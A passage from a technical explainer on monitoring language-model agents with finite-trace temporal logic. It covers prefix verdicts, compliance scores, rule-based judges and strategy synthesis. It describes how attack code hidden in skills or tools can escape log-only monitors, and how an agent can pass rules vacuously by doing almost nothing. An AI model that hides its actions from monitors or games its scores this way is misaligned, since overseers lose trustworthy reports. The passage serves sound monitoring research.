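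| G(p → F r) | nothing owed | nothing owed | nothing owed | nothing owed | receipt owed |
| ¬c W k | waiting | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Both automata end in an accepting state on the good trace and in a non-accepting state on the bad one. The program checks each new step with one lookup and stores only the current state, however long the run is. Xiao and colleagues, who supervise language-model agents with such automata, describe this as the standard way to build a monitor. The same automata can also be used to block a tool call before it happens or to compute a strategy for the agent.

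### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

"Accepting" only answers what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) also ask whether the verdict could still change. This gives four prefix verdicts, which one can read off the DFA by checking which states are reachable from the current one:

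| Verdict | If the run stopped now | If the run continues | State of the DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled true | satisfied | every continuation satisfies the formula | accepting, and only accepting states are reachable |
| True so far | satisfied | some continuation violates it | accepting, but a rejecting state is reachable |
| False so far | violated | some continuation satisfies it | rejecting, but an accepting state is reachable |
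| Settled false | violated | every continuation violates it | rejecting, and only rejecting states are reachable |

The paper's printed rule for "false so far" contains a mistake, because it requires both that an accepting state be reachable and that only rejecting states be reachable, which is impossible. The test needs a deterministic automaton, because in an NFA the same trace can lead to both an accepting state and a rejecting one.

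In the confirmation automaton, "waiting" means true so far, "released" means settled true and "violated" means settled false. The verdict on the bad trace is therefore final at step 2, three steps before the end. In the receipt automaton, "nothing owed" means true so far and "receipt owed" means false so far. Each state is reachable from the other, so neither verdict is final until the run ends.

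The possible verdicts depend on the form of the rule:

| Formula | Settled true before the end | Settled false before the end |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬d | never | at the first deletion |
| F r | at the first receipt | never |
| ¬c W k | at the first confirmation, if no cancellation came earlier | at the first cancellation, if no confirmation has come |
| G(w → G ¬p) | never | at the first fee charged at or after a withdrawal |
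| G(p → F r) | never | never |
| G(p → (r ∨ X(r ∨ X r))) | never | two steps after a fee, if there is still no receipt |
| F(last ∧ t) | never | never |

A prohibition such as G ¬d starts as true so far. One deletion settles it as false, but it can't be settled as true until the run ends, because the agent could still delete the record at the next step. F r starts as false so far. One receipt settles it as true, and it is settled as false only if the run ends without one. G(p → F r) can't be settled either way before the run ends, because the agent could still send a missing receipt or charge another fee. A company that wants to detect missing receipts during the run needs to set a deadline for sending them.

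These verdicts depend on every logically possible continuation, including those that can't happen in practice. F r is still only false so far even if the agent has lost access to its email tool. Adding known facts as extra formulas can settle verdicts earlier. For example, if nothing happens after the ticket closes, the company can add G(t → last). The conjunction of this formula and F r then becomes settled false as soon as the agent closes the ticket without having sent a receipt.

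Tools for LTL also check unfinished traces, but they consider infinite continuations. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies formula progression, which rewrites an LTL formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and the prefixes that settle such a formula. The same formula can get different verdicts under LTL and LTLf. In the earlier example of two agents who must answer every message, the outcome under LTL stays open as long as they never send at the same step. Under LTLf, the formula is settled as false before the first message, because no finite trace satisfies it.

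### Which part is still open?

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) marks every subformula as true, false or open, because a single verdict on a long formula doesn't show what the agent has achieved so far. In its example, an agent has to collect two keys, a task written F keyA ∧ F keyB. Once the agent has key A, F keyA is true, while F keyB and the whole formula are open. The method also records the order of events, so it distinguishes a run that found key A first from one that found key B first. The paper proposes the method for reinforcement learning, where an agent could use the record to try out different ways of completing a task.

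The statuses are less exact than prefix verdicts. If φ is open, the algorithm also labels φ ∧ ¬φ open, although no continuation can make it true. "Open" therefore means that the algorithm hasn't found an answer, though the answer may already be fixed.

When rules conflict, checking each one separately can miss a violation that is already certain. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example in the 2020 paper, about customers who register for an event. Each payment must lead to a ticket, and nobody may both cancel and get a ticket. One customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. The first rule is now false so far and the second is true so far, so each, taken alone, could still be satisfied. But the first rule requires a ticket that the second forbids. An automaton for the conjunction of the rules shows "settled false" as soon as the customer cancels.

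The earlier conflict between charging for every cancellation, G(c → F p), and never charging after a withdrawal, G(w → G ¬p), works the same way. After {v}, {k}, {w}, neither rule on its own prevents the agent from cancelling, but the combined automaton shows that cancelling now would make it impossible to satisfy both. De Giacomo and colleagues use the combined automaton to list the actions forbidden at each point in a run. They also run a separate automaton for each rule to see which one is at risk of being violated.

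Their paper also uses the verdicts inside new rules. For example, a compensation rule requires a customer who has both collected a ticket and cancelled to return the ticket afterwards. LTLf can describe the prefixes that could still satisfy a formula, although the paper argues that in general it can't and writes such rules in LDLf for that reason. The automaton for these prefixes is the original one with different accepting states, and changing the accepting states doesn't give an automaton the ability to count that LTLf lacks. LDLf may still be more convenient here, because an automaton can be translated directly into an LDLf formula.

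### Runs that hit a limit

When a run is complete, nothing more can happen, so the two provisional verdicts become final. De Giacomo and colleagues count "true so far" as compliance and "false so far" as a violation. This is correct only if the agent had finished. Language-model agents often stop because they reach a limit on steps or tokens, and the trace is then only a prefix of what the agent would have done.

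Suppose the good trace stops after step 4, so that it reads {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}.

| Formula | Prefix verdict | If the agent had finished | If a limit stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬c W k | settled true | satisfied | satisfied |
| G ¬d | true so far | satisfied | no deletion so far |
| G(p → F r) | false so far | violated | receipt still owed |
| F(last ∧ t) | false so far | violated | ticket still open |

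An agent that charges the fee and considers the job done without sending a receipt has broken the receipt rule, but if a limit stopped the agent one step before it sent the receipt, the trace doesn't show that it broke the rule. Settled verdicts don't depend on why the run stopped, so the unconfirmed cancellation in the bad trace would be a violation even if a limit had stopped the run after step 2.

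The log therefore has to record why each run ended, and the eight propositions don't capture this. If a checker treats every trace as complete, agents stopped by a limit look worse on obligations and better on prohibitions. An agent stopped after 20 steps had less time to send its receipts than one that ran for 200, but also fewer opportunities to delete something.

It seems better to report the unsettled verdicts separately than to leave out the cut-off runs, because leaving them out would mean that an agent that loops until it hits the limit never counts as having missed a receipt. But if the agent knew it had only 30 tool calls, managing them was part of the task, and it is reasonable to treat the limit as the end of the run.

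Someone who needs a single formula can add a proposition x that is true at the last step of a cut-off run. G(p → F(r ∨ x)) then holds even if a receipt is missing because the run was cut off. But this formula counts an unresolved case as a success, so a report should still show how often x occurred.

### Rules about the past

"Cancel only if the customer has confirmed earlier" refers to the past, while ¬c W k expresses it by looking ahead from step 1. Past-time LTLf can state it more directly. It has the operators Y (yesterday) and S (since), which appeared above, and two abbreviations:

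- O φ (once) means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
- H φ (historically) means that φ holds now and held at every earlier step.

A pure-past formula uses only past operators. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* defines its evaluation as starting at the last step of the trace instead of the first. The confirmation rule becomes H(c → O k), which means that at every step so far where the agent cancelled, the customer had confirmed at that step or earlier. This is equivalent to ¬c W k. H(c → Y O k) requires the confirmation at a strictly earlier step.

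A program can evaluate these formulas while the run is in progress, because each value depends only on the current step and the previous one. O k is true if k is true now or O k was true one step ago. To check H(c → O k), the program only needs to store one bit for whether the customer has confirmed and another for whether the rule has held so far. Once the rule has failed, the confirmation bit no longer matters, so the states are again "waiting", "released" and "violated".

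According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, a system called TemporalGuard applies past-time safety policies to conversations with language models. It turns the messages into propositions and treats the conversation as a trace. The survey also lists deadlines among the rules that past-time logic can express. For the cancellation agent, "a receipt within two steps of every fee" becomes

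H ¬(Y Y p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬Y r ∧ ¬Y Y r)

There must be no step where the agent charged a fee two steps earlier and has sent no receipt since. A run that ends less than two steps after the charge, such as {p}, {t}, satisfies this formula, so the formula matches the weak-next version of the deadline.

In general, a program needs at most one bit for each subformula of a pure-past formula. With m subformulas, the DFA therefore has at most about 2^m states, compared with 2^(2^m) for a future formula. In the backward grid at the start of this section, each column depends only on the column to its right, so a small deterministic automaton could check a future formula if it read the trace from the end; reading forwards, it has to track several possibilities at once. For a past formula, each column depends only on the column to its left, so a small automaton can read forwards. *First-Order vs. Second-Order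 Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) includes the theorem that replacing X with Y and U with S in a future formula gives a past formula that accepts exactly the reversed traces.

A pair of mirror-image requirements shows how large the difference can be. The first is that the last step exactly repeats some earlier step:

F(¬last ∧ (v ↔ F(last ∧ v)) ∧ (k ↔ F(last ∧ k)) ∧ …)

The formula has one such part for each of the eight propositions. Any step could turn out to be the last, so a DFA that reads forwards must keep track of which of the 256 possible sets have already occurred. This takes at least 2^256 states, a number with 78 digits. The mirror image is that some later step exactly repeats the first one:

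O(¬first ∧ (v ↔ O(first ∧ v)) ∧ (k ↔ O(first ∧ k)) ∧ …)

Here "first" is true only at step 1. The automaton only has to store the first step and detect whether it recurs, so 258 states are enough.

Rewriting a rule as a pure-past formula doesn't shrink its automaton, because equivalent formulas have the same smallest DFA. LTLf and pure-past LTLf can express the same conditions, so the first requirement also has a pure-past version. The advantage of pure-past LTLf is that a short formula can't produce an automaton as large as this requirement's, so the pure-past version has to be very long, for example a list covering all 256 sets.

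*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) recommends past-time logic for properties it expresses naturally. These include "only if" rules, but often not obligations. The pure-past version of G(p → F r) is ¬(¬r S (p ∧ ¬r)), which means every fee so far has a receipt from the same step or a later one. Both versions give the same two-state automaton, but most people would probably find the future version easier to read.

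## How are formulas used to measure the behaviour of language-model agents?

Many tests of language-model agents check only the result, such as the final answer or the final state of a database. Suppose the cancellation agent produces the trace {v}, {c}, {k}, {p}, {r, t}, cancelling the booking one step before the customer confirms, when the customer could still have said no. The database ends in the same state as after the good trace, {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, so a test of the final state passes both runs. Only the good trace satisfies the formula ¬c W k, "no cancellation until the customer confirms".

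Agents often complete a task while breaking rules. In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) gave a web agent tasks in six environments and measured how often it followed the relevant policies when it succeeded. The rate ranged from 22.8% on GitLab, a platform for software projects, to 67.9% on a maps site.

### From tool calls to a trace

For the cancellation agent, the labelling might turn a log of messages and tool calls into a trace like this:

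| Log entry | Step of the trace |
|---|---|
| `verify_identity(customer=204)` returns "match" | {v} |
| The customer writes "Yes, please cancel it" | {k} |
| `cancel_booking(id=17)` returns "done" | {c} |
| `charge_fee(id=17)` returns "card declined" | {} |
| `charge_fee(id=17)` returns "paid" | {p} |

If every call to `charge_fee` made p true, this trace would contain two fees, and the agent would exceed a limit of one. AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's language for agent traces, therefore has one predicate for calling a tool and another for calling it and getting a particular result.

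The customer's message is harder to handle because AgentLTL's traces contain only tool calls. A developer could give the agent a tool for recording confirmations, but the evidence that the customer agreed would then come from the agent itself.

Some effects don't appear in the log. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a script, `audit.py`. The script secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later step deletes it. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the final file system looks clean. The paper's framework, RAS-Eval, also inspects the files and other facts mentioned in the formulas while the agent is working, so it detects the directory before it is deleted.

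To measure how much this matters, Fu and colleagues checked the same attacked runs with less and less information. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the formulas detected a successful attack. A "skill package" is a folder of instructions and code that a user installs to extend an agent.

| Information available to the checker | All attacks | Code hidden in a skill package | Code hidden in a tool |
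|---|---|---|---|
| Tool events, and the environment throughout the run | 93.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Tool events, and the environment at the end | 73.9% | 20.0% | 96.5% |
| Tool events only | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

A checker that used only the tool log would have reported that no attack through hidden tool code succeeded, when all of them did.

### The compliance score

A single formula gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a set of formulas can give a number. Elkoussy and Perez assign each formula a positive weight and define the compliance score as

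C = 1 − (total weight of the violated formulas) / (total weight of all formulas)

The score is 1 if the trace satisfies every formula and 0 if it satisfies none.

The six rules tested earlier on the two example traces were v, F(last ∧ t), G ¬d, ¬c W k, G(p → F r) and G(w → G ¬p). The good trace satisfies all six, so it scores 1. The bad trace, {v}, {c}, {k}, {w}, {p}, satisfies only v and G ¬d. It breaks the other four, so with equal weights it scores 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

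Different weights can change both the scores and the ranking, as with the bad trace and two other faulty runs. In the "unfinished" run, {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, the agent never sends the receipt or closes the ticket. In the "unconfirmed" run, {v}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, it does everything except ask the customer.

| Weights | Bad trace | Unfinished | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
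| ¬c W k has weight 5, the others 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| v and G ¬d have weight 4, the others 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, cancelling without permission scores better than forgetting the paperwork. Giving the confirmation rule a weight of 5 reverses the order. If the company sets the pass mark at 0.5, the bad trace fails with the first two sets of weights and passes with the third, even though the agent behaved the same way.

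Splitting a rule into several formulas has a similar effect to raising its weight. The nine formulas translated from the company's instructions cover mostly the same requirements as these six, but the bad trace satisfies four of the nine, so its score rises to 0.44. A score is therefore meaningful only with its list of formulas and weights, and scores from different rule sets aren't comparable.

An agent can also score well by doing very little. The trace {v}, {t}, where the agent verifies the customer and closes the ticket, satisfies all six rules and scores 1. The rules about cancellations, fees and withdrawals hold vacuously, because their conditions are never met. Reporting how many conditional rules had their condition met helps, as does including a formula that requires the task itself, such as the earlier rule F k → F(c ∨ w). Violations of the most serious rules also need a separate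 count, because an average over thousands of runs can hide them.

### The rules in AgentLTL

AgentLTL combines the LTLf operators with quantifiers over logged values. Its basic predicates describe the whole run, so Called(search) is true at every step if the agent calls the search tool at any step. Elkoussy and Perez give G(search → F cite) as the rule that a citation must follow every search. The trace {cite}, {search} violates this formula if search and cite are ordinary propositions, but satisfies it if they are replaced by Called(search) and Called(cite), because both predicates are true at every step. A condition on a particular step requires a custom predicate, which receives the step number.

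An agent that answers from memory may call no tools, so AgentLTL also has to handle empty traces, which LTLf excludes. On an empty trace, every formula that begins with G is true and every formula that begins with F is false.

Elkoussy and Perez sort their benchmark's rules into six layers, so that different kinds of mistake affect the score separately. The predicates listed in this table concern the whole run and need no temporal operators, but most have simple LTLf equivalents. Here a and b are calls to two different tools, with one call per step. The last column gives the range of pass rates for seven models working without intervention.

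| Layer | Requirement | LTLf equivalent | Weight | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent calls the right tool and not the forbidden one | F a ∧ ¬F b | 2 | 65.2–100% |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Some call uses the arguments given in the prompt | F a′, where a′ means "a with these arguments" | 1.5 | 74.1–100% |
| 3. Whole sequence | The calls follow the reference order, possibly with others in between | F(a ∧ X F(b ∧ …)) | 4 | 11.1–68.6% |
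| 4. Order of pairs | The first a comes before the first b | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | 3 | 14.4–80.5% |
| 5. Counts | The agent calls a tool a set number of times | for one call: F a ∧ ¬F(a ∧ X F a) | 3 | 86.4–98.3% |
| 6. Exact arguments | A call has exactly the right arguments, including computed values | F a″, where a″ means "a with exactly these arguments" | 1 | 68.1–99.6% |

The weights apply to each rule, and layers 3 to 5 together make up about 73% of the total. Exact arguments get little weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes every later value wrong.

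### Seven models and twelve procedures

The benchmark has 12 templates for procedures, such as repeating a call until a total reaches a target, or treating list items differently depending on their value. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program carries out the procedure once, and this reference run provides the correct answer and the rules.

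Each template has five levels of difficulty, with reference runs of 2 to 50 calls. Elkoussy and Perez ran each model six times on every combination of template and level, for 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the first setting, the software did not intervene. In the second, it blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, it also blocked such calls, and ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

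The models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but made the calls in a different order from the reference run. Pairwise ordering alone accounted for 55–77% of the weight they lost. The table shows compliance and the percentage of correct answers, with and without warnings.

| Model | Compliance | With warnings | Correct answers | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
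| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |

A model's compliance often differs from its rate of correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly, but its calls passed the whole-sequence check only 15.3% of the time. On one template, Gemma-4-26B had a compliance of 96.5% but answered only 6.7% of the tasks correctly. Across all 84 combinations of model and template, the correlation between the two measures was 0.60.

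Elkoussy and Perez think that many of the ordering failures are shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires one at a time. But a rule based on a single reference run can reject harmless changes. Suppose the agent must process the numbers 2, 3 and 4, using tool b for even numbers and tool c for odd ones, and then add up the results. The reference run calls b, c, b. An agent that handles the even numbers first calls b, b, c and gets the same total, but it fails the whole-sequence rule. The order matters if the company has a reason for it, as it does for asking before cancelling, but it usually doesn't matter in a sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score on ordering may therefore be due as much to overly strict rules as to the model's mistakes.

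Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but increased the share of correct answers for only two. The average gain of 1.9 percentage points in correct answers comes entirely from those two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compliance rose by 8.8 points while the share of correct answers fell by 23.3 points. Ending runs after repeated violations lowered the share of correct answers for all seven models.

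The higher compliance doesn't show that a model would follow the procedure unaided, because the warnings come from the same rules that determine the score. The software issued 62,811 warnings about the whole sequence and 61,111 about arguments from the prompt. But under the published definitions, neither kind of rule can be settled false during a run, because the agent could still make the missing calls later. The software must have applied a stricter check during the run than the definitions describe.

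### Training a model on the score

Because the score is a number, it can also serve as a reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward depended on compliance, a quarter on the answer, and a quarter on how closely the calls matched the reference run.

| Test | Tasks | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
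| Familiar procedures, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Two procedures left out of training | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| The full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

On the procedures left out of training, correct answers rose by 38.5 percentage points, from 3 of 39 to 18 of 39, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. With new tool names, the gain in correct answers was almost the same, but compliance rose by only 12.5 points. These gains suggest the model learned something about following procedures beyond the names and sequences in its training tasks.

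The gains can't be credited to compliance alone, because the other half of the reward favoured correct answers and the reference sequence. Performance also fell on a small nested-loop task that appeared in training, from six correct answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the original model had made very short runs that happened to pass, while the trained model attempted the full loop and failed. The trained model still got nothing right on the benchmark's hardest nested-loop template.

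### Do the answers come from the tools?

An agent can make all the required calls and still ignore what they return. To test for this, Elkoussy and Perez wrote a quantified rule that requires every file path, function name or other identifier in the final answer to appear in a file that the agent opened. They call an answer that satisfies this rule "grounded".

Three models answered 160 questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. The default prompt told them to read the code and not rely on memory. A stricter prompt told them to use only what they had read and otherwise to say they didn't know.

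| Model and prompt | Correct answers | Grounded answers | Both correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 10.9% | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 7.9% | 54.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 49.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 59.7% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 48.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 48.1% | 13.1% | 3.4% |

With the default prompt, the two larger models got about half the answers right, and none of those correct answers was grounded. The rule for grounding is too strict for this result to show that the models answered from memory. A path that the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count as support, and a single unsupported name makes a long answer ungrounded. In one run, the answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names had support.

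The rule can also be too lenient. Qwen3.5-9B often opened the wrong file and then named it, so its answer was grounded but wrong. "I don't know" is also grounded, because it contains no names to check. Most of the apparent improvement from the strict prompt was vacuous, because such refusals made up 91.7% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B.

If the models were answering from memory, they would probably do better on famous projects. Elkoussy and Perez report this pattern in their main text, with 52.0% of answers correct for the most popular projects and 24.0% for the least popular. But their detailed table reverses the two figures, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the models relied on memory.

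### Rules from tasks and policies

A reference run is only one source of rules. In RAS-Eval, a language-model agent writes formulas for each task, runs the task once, and revises any formula that seems to reject a successful run. Fu and colleagues obtained 956 formulas for 200 ordinary tasks this way. They checked a sample by hand and changed 128 formulas, mostly because these were too restrictive. Some of the unchecked formulas may also be too restrictive. For 800 further tasks with attacks, another agent wrote formulas describing the harm the attacker wanted to cause.

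RAS-Eval reports the average share of a task's formulas that the agent satisfies, which is the compliance score with equal weights. It uses LTL with past operators, not LTLf, and extends each finished run to an infinite one. After the last step, propositions about tool calls become false, while propositions about the environment keep their final values. This treats events and lasting conditions differently, as mixed traces require. But the formulas need some care:

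- RAS-Eval adds a step before the first event, so the start condition v would always be false. The correct version is X v.
- F(last ∧ t) is always false too, as on any infinite run. If "closed" is a fact about the environment, F G closed requires the ticket to be closed at the end.

Chen and colleagues take their rules from policy documents, such as company handbooks and the EU's AI Act. In their system, ShieldAgent, GPT-4o extracts each policy, translates it into LTL, and then splits vague rules and merges duplicates. Human experts may review the results. When the monitored agent proposes an action, language models and other tools decide which propositions are true, and a program checks the relevant rules.

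ShieldAgent learns the weights of its rules from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and uses the weights to compare taking an action with not taking it. Suppose the user has set the system's tolerance to zero, the agent has cancelled a booking, and the customer has then withdrawn consent. A rule with weight 2 forbids a fee after a withdrawal, and a rule with weight 1 requires a fee after a cancellation. Charging satisfies rules with a total weight of 1, and not charging satisfies rules with a total weight of 2, so ShieldAgent would block the charge. If the weights were reversed, it would allow the charge. Learned weights make the system less sensitive to badly translated rules, but they also allow another rule to override a prohibition.

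The three systems measure different things, so their main figures don't form a ranking.

| | Logic | Who wrote the rules | Benchmark | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez | LTLf operators with quantifiers and whole-run predicates | A program, from one reference run per task | 12 arithmetic procedures | Compliance of 0.60 to 0.91 for seven models |
| Fu and colleagues | LTL with past operators | Language-model agents, with some checks by hand | 200 ordinary tasks and 800 with attacks | 93.8% of attacks detected as successful, against 47.0% from tool events alone |
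| Chen and colleagues | LTL with learned weights | GPT-4o, from policy documents | 3,110 recorded runs in six web environments | About 91% of runs classified correctly |

None of the three uses plain LTLf, unlike the agent contracts of Xiao and colleagues.

### Formulas compared with model judges

The usual alternative is to give the log to a language model and ask whether the agent behaved well. This requires no formulas, and a model can flag problems that nobody thought to forbid, but its verdicts are less stable. Fu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge 800 runs, then changed the logs in four ways without altering the agent's actions. They added a closing claim that the run was safe, added a claim that it was unsafe, condensed the log, or removed the agent's reasoning.

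| Judge | Verdict on the task changed at least once | Verdict on security changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Model reading the log | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| Model acting as an agent, with access to the files | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| Formulas | 0% | 0% |

Fu and colleagues don't report how much repeated judgements of an unchanged log vary, so some of these changes may be random. The zeros for the formulas follow from the design, because none of the four edits affected the recorded events. They show that the method is repeatable but don't establish that it is correct.

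Still, the judges' verdicts depended heavily on how they received the evidence. For attacks through code hidden in a tool, the measured success rate was 92.5% when the model read the log, 10.0% when the same model acted as an agent, and 99.0% when formulas were used.

Elkoussy and Perez also compared their grounding rule with a model judge. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. They agreed on 77.6% of answers, but would have agreed on about 75% if each had accepted answers at random at those rates. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treats satisfying the rule as necessary but not sufficient. This is inconsistent with their percentages, which imply that the rule rejected about six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted. The rule and the judge seem to measure different things, and the comparison can't show which is more accurate.

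A better test of correctness is to compare the formulas with checks that people have written. Fu and colleagues did this on AgentDojo, an existing security benchmark with its own checking code. The formulas agreed with that code on 95.2% of security verdicts and 84.5% of verdicts on whether the agent completed the task. Some disagreements arose because AgentDojo requires particular words in the final answer, and others because a formula specified one way of doing the task and rejected another that was just as good. Agreement was probably higher on security because it is easier to allow for alternatives when describing a specific harm than when describing success.

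Checking formulas is also faster than having a model read the log. One verification in RAS-Eval took about 0.3 seconds, or at most 7 to 11 seconds per run when repeated after every event. The model reading the log took 37 to 59 seconds, and the model acting as an agent took 91 to 104 seconds. These times don't include writing the formulas, which may take longer than checking them if a company has few runs to check.

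A set of formulas can detect violations only of the rules it includes. RAS-Eval's security formulas cover only the harms its attacks were designed to cause, so an agent that did some other damage would pass. A model judge might detect that damage, so it is worth having one read a sample of the runs that satisfy every formula.

Models can also be useful inside a formula-based check. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o with the same policies. When they gave it the complete policy and asked for a verdict, it identified 31.5% of the violated rules. When they asked about each rule separately, it identified about 72%, but it also wrongly flagged about 17% of safe runs, because a single mistaken answer flagged the whole run. ShieldAgent, which uses GPT-4o to judge individual propositions and a program to evaluate the logic, identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged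 4.8% of safe runs. Its learned weights and extra tools probably account for part of the difference.

For the cancellation agent, a model could label each customer message as a confirmation or not, and checking ¬c W k against the log would then show whether the agent cancelled before the customer confirmed. The result is only as reliable as the labels, but a person can check them one message at a time. If the company saves the labels with the log, it can correct a mistaken one and recompute the result without running the model again.

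## What happens when the formula is given to the agent as its goal?

An agent given a formula as its goal faces a harder problem than a program that can check the formula in a single pass over a recorded run. The agent must act before it knows how the run will continue, and it controls only some of the propositions. In the cancellation example, the agent decides whether to cancel the booking (c), charge the fee (p), send a receipt (r), delete the record (d) or close the ticket (t). The customer decides whether to confirm (k) or withdraw consent (w).

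A formula can therefore be satisfiable but impossible for the agent to guarantee. Many traces satisfy F k, but the agent can't make the customer confirm. To guarantee a formula, the agent needs a strategy (a rule that gives its next action for every possible history) under which every run satisfies the formula, whatever the customer does. Computing such a strategy from a formula is called synthesis.

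### A game on the automaton

In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi treat synthesis as a game between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent doesn't control. The game is played on the formula's deterministic automaton. At each step, both players set their propositions and the automaton changes state. The agent wins if the automaton reaches an accepting state, where the agent can stop.

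The goal (¬c W k) ∧ F c requires the agent to cancel at some point, but not before the customer confirms.

| State | Accepting? | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | no | moves to "released" if only k holds, to "violated" if only c holds, and to "done" if both hold |
| Released | no | moves to "done" if c holds |
| Done | yes | stays |
| Violated | no | stays |

A program solves the game backwards, starting with the set of accepting states, here just "done". In each round, it adds every state where the agent has a choice that leads into the set whatever the environment does. "Released" joins in the first round, because the agent can cancel. "Waiting" never joins, because if the customer says nothing, cancelling leads to "violated" and not cancelling leads back to "waiting". The final set, called the winning region, doesn't contain the start state, so no strategy guarantees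 the goal.

To win, the agent has to move at each step to a state that joined the winning region in an earlier round than its current state did. If it only stays within the region, it may never finish. For example, an agent that has the confirmation but keeps putting off the cancellation remains in "released" forever.

Who moves first within a step can also matter. The goal c ↔ k requires the agent to cancel at step 1 exactly if the customer confirms at step 1. The agent can guarantee this if it sees the customer's choice first, but not otherwise. De Giacomo and Vardi define strategies that depend on the environment's current choice, but their procedure for computing the winning region has the agent choose first.

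Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the running time of any method grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This growth comes from building the deterministic automaton. Solving the game afterwards takes time proportional to the number of states. Synthesis for infinite traces is in the same complexity class, but De Giacomo and Vardi argue that LTLf is easier in practice because making an automaton deterministic is much simpler for finite traces.

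### Assumptions about the environment

If the agent knew that the customer would confirm within the first three steps, it could achieve the goal above by waiting for the confirmation and then cancelling. The problem has to include this knowledge explicitly, because synthesis otherwise allows for every possible environment, including a customer who never answers.

Assumptions are easy to state incorrectly. When De Giacomo and Vardi express planning as synthesis, they join the description of how actions change the world to the goal with "and". Read literally, the combined formula lets the environment defeat the agent by breaking the laws of the world, for instance by keeping a door shut after the agent has opened it.

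The obvious repair, "assumption → goal", causes a different problem when the agent decides when the run ends. The formula F k → ((¬c W k) ∧ F c) is true on the one-step trace {t} because the agent closes the ticket before the customer can confirm, which makes the assumption F k false.

*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* avoids this by using the assumption to limit which strategies the environment may use, instead of including it in the goal. The assumption must hold on every prefix of the run, so "the customer confirms within three steps" becomes k ∨ weak next (k ∨ weak next k), where k means that the customer confirms. The agent then gains nothing by stopping early, because it must still achieve the goal itself. The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. Otherwise, no environment strategies would remain, and every agent strategy would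 win vacuously.

### Goals that an idle agent satisfies

The rule G(p → F r) requires a receipt to follow every fee. The start state of its automaton is already accepting, so an agent that is free to stop can satisfy the rule by never charging a fee. Doing nothing also satisfies a ban on deleting records and most of the other rules in the cancellation example. A vacuous pass is only weak evidence in a test of recorded runs, but when the formula is the agent's goal, doing nothing is a correct solution and often the easiest to find.

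Prohibitions and conditional obligations therefore need a positive goal beside them. The agent can satisfy the earlier rule F k → F(c ∨ w), which requires a cancellation if the customer confirms and doesn't withdraw, by closing the ticket before the customer says anything. Adding F(last ∧ t) and ¬t W (k ∨ w) prevents this, since the agent has to finish by closing the ticket and can't close it until the customer has answered. But then the agent can't guarantee success if the customer never answers, so the problem also needs an assumption that the customer answers, or a rule for what to do if they don't.

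### Duties and rights

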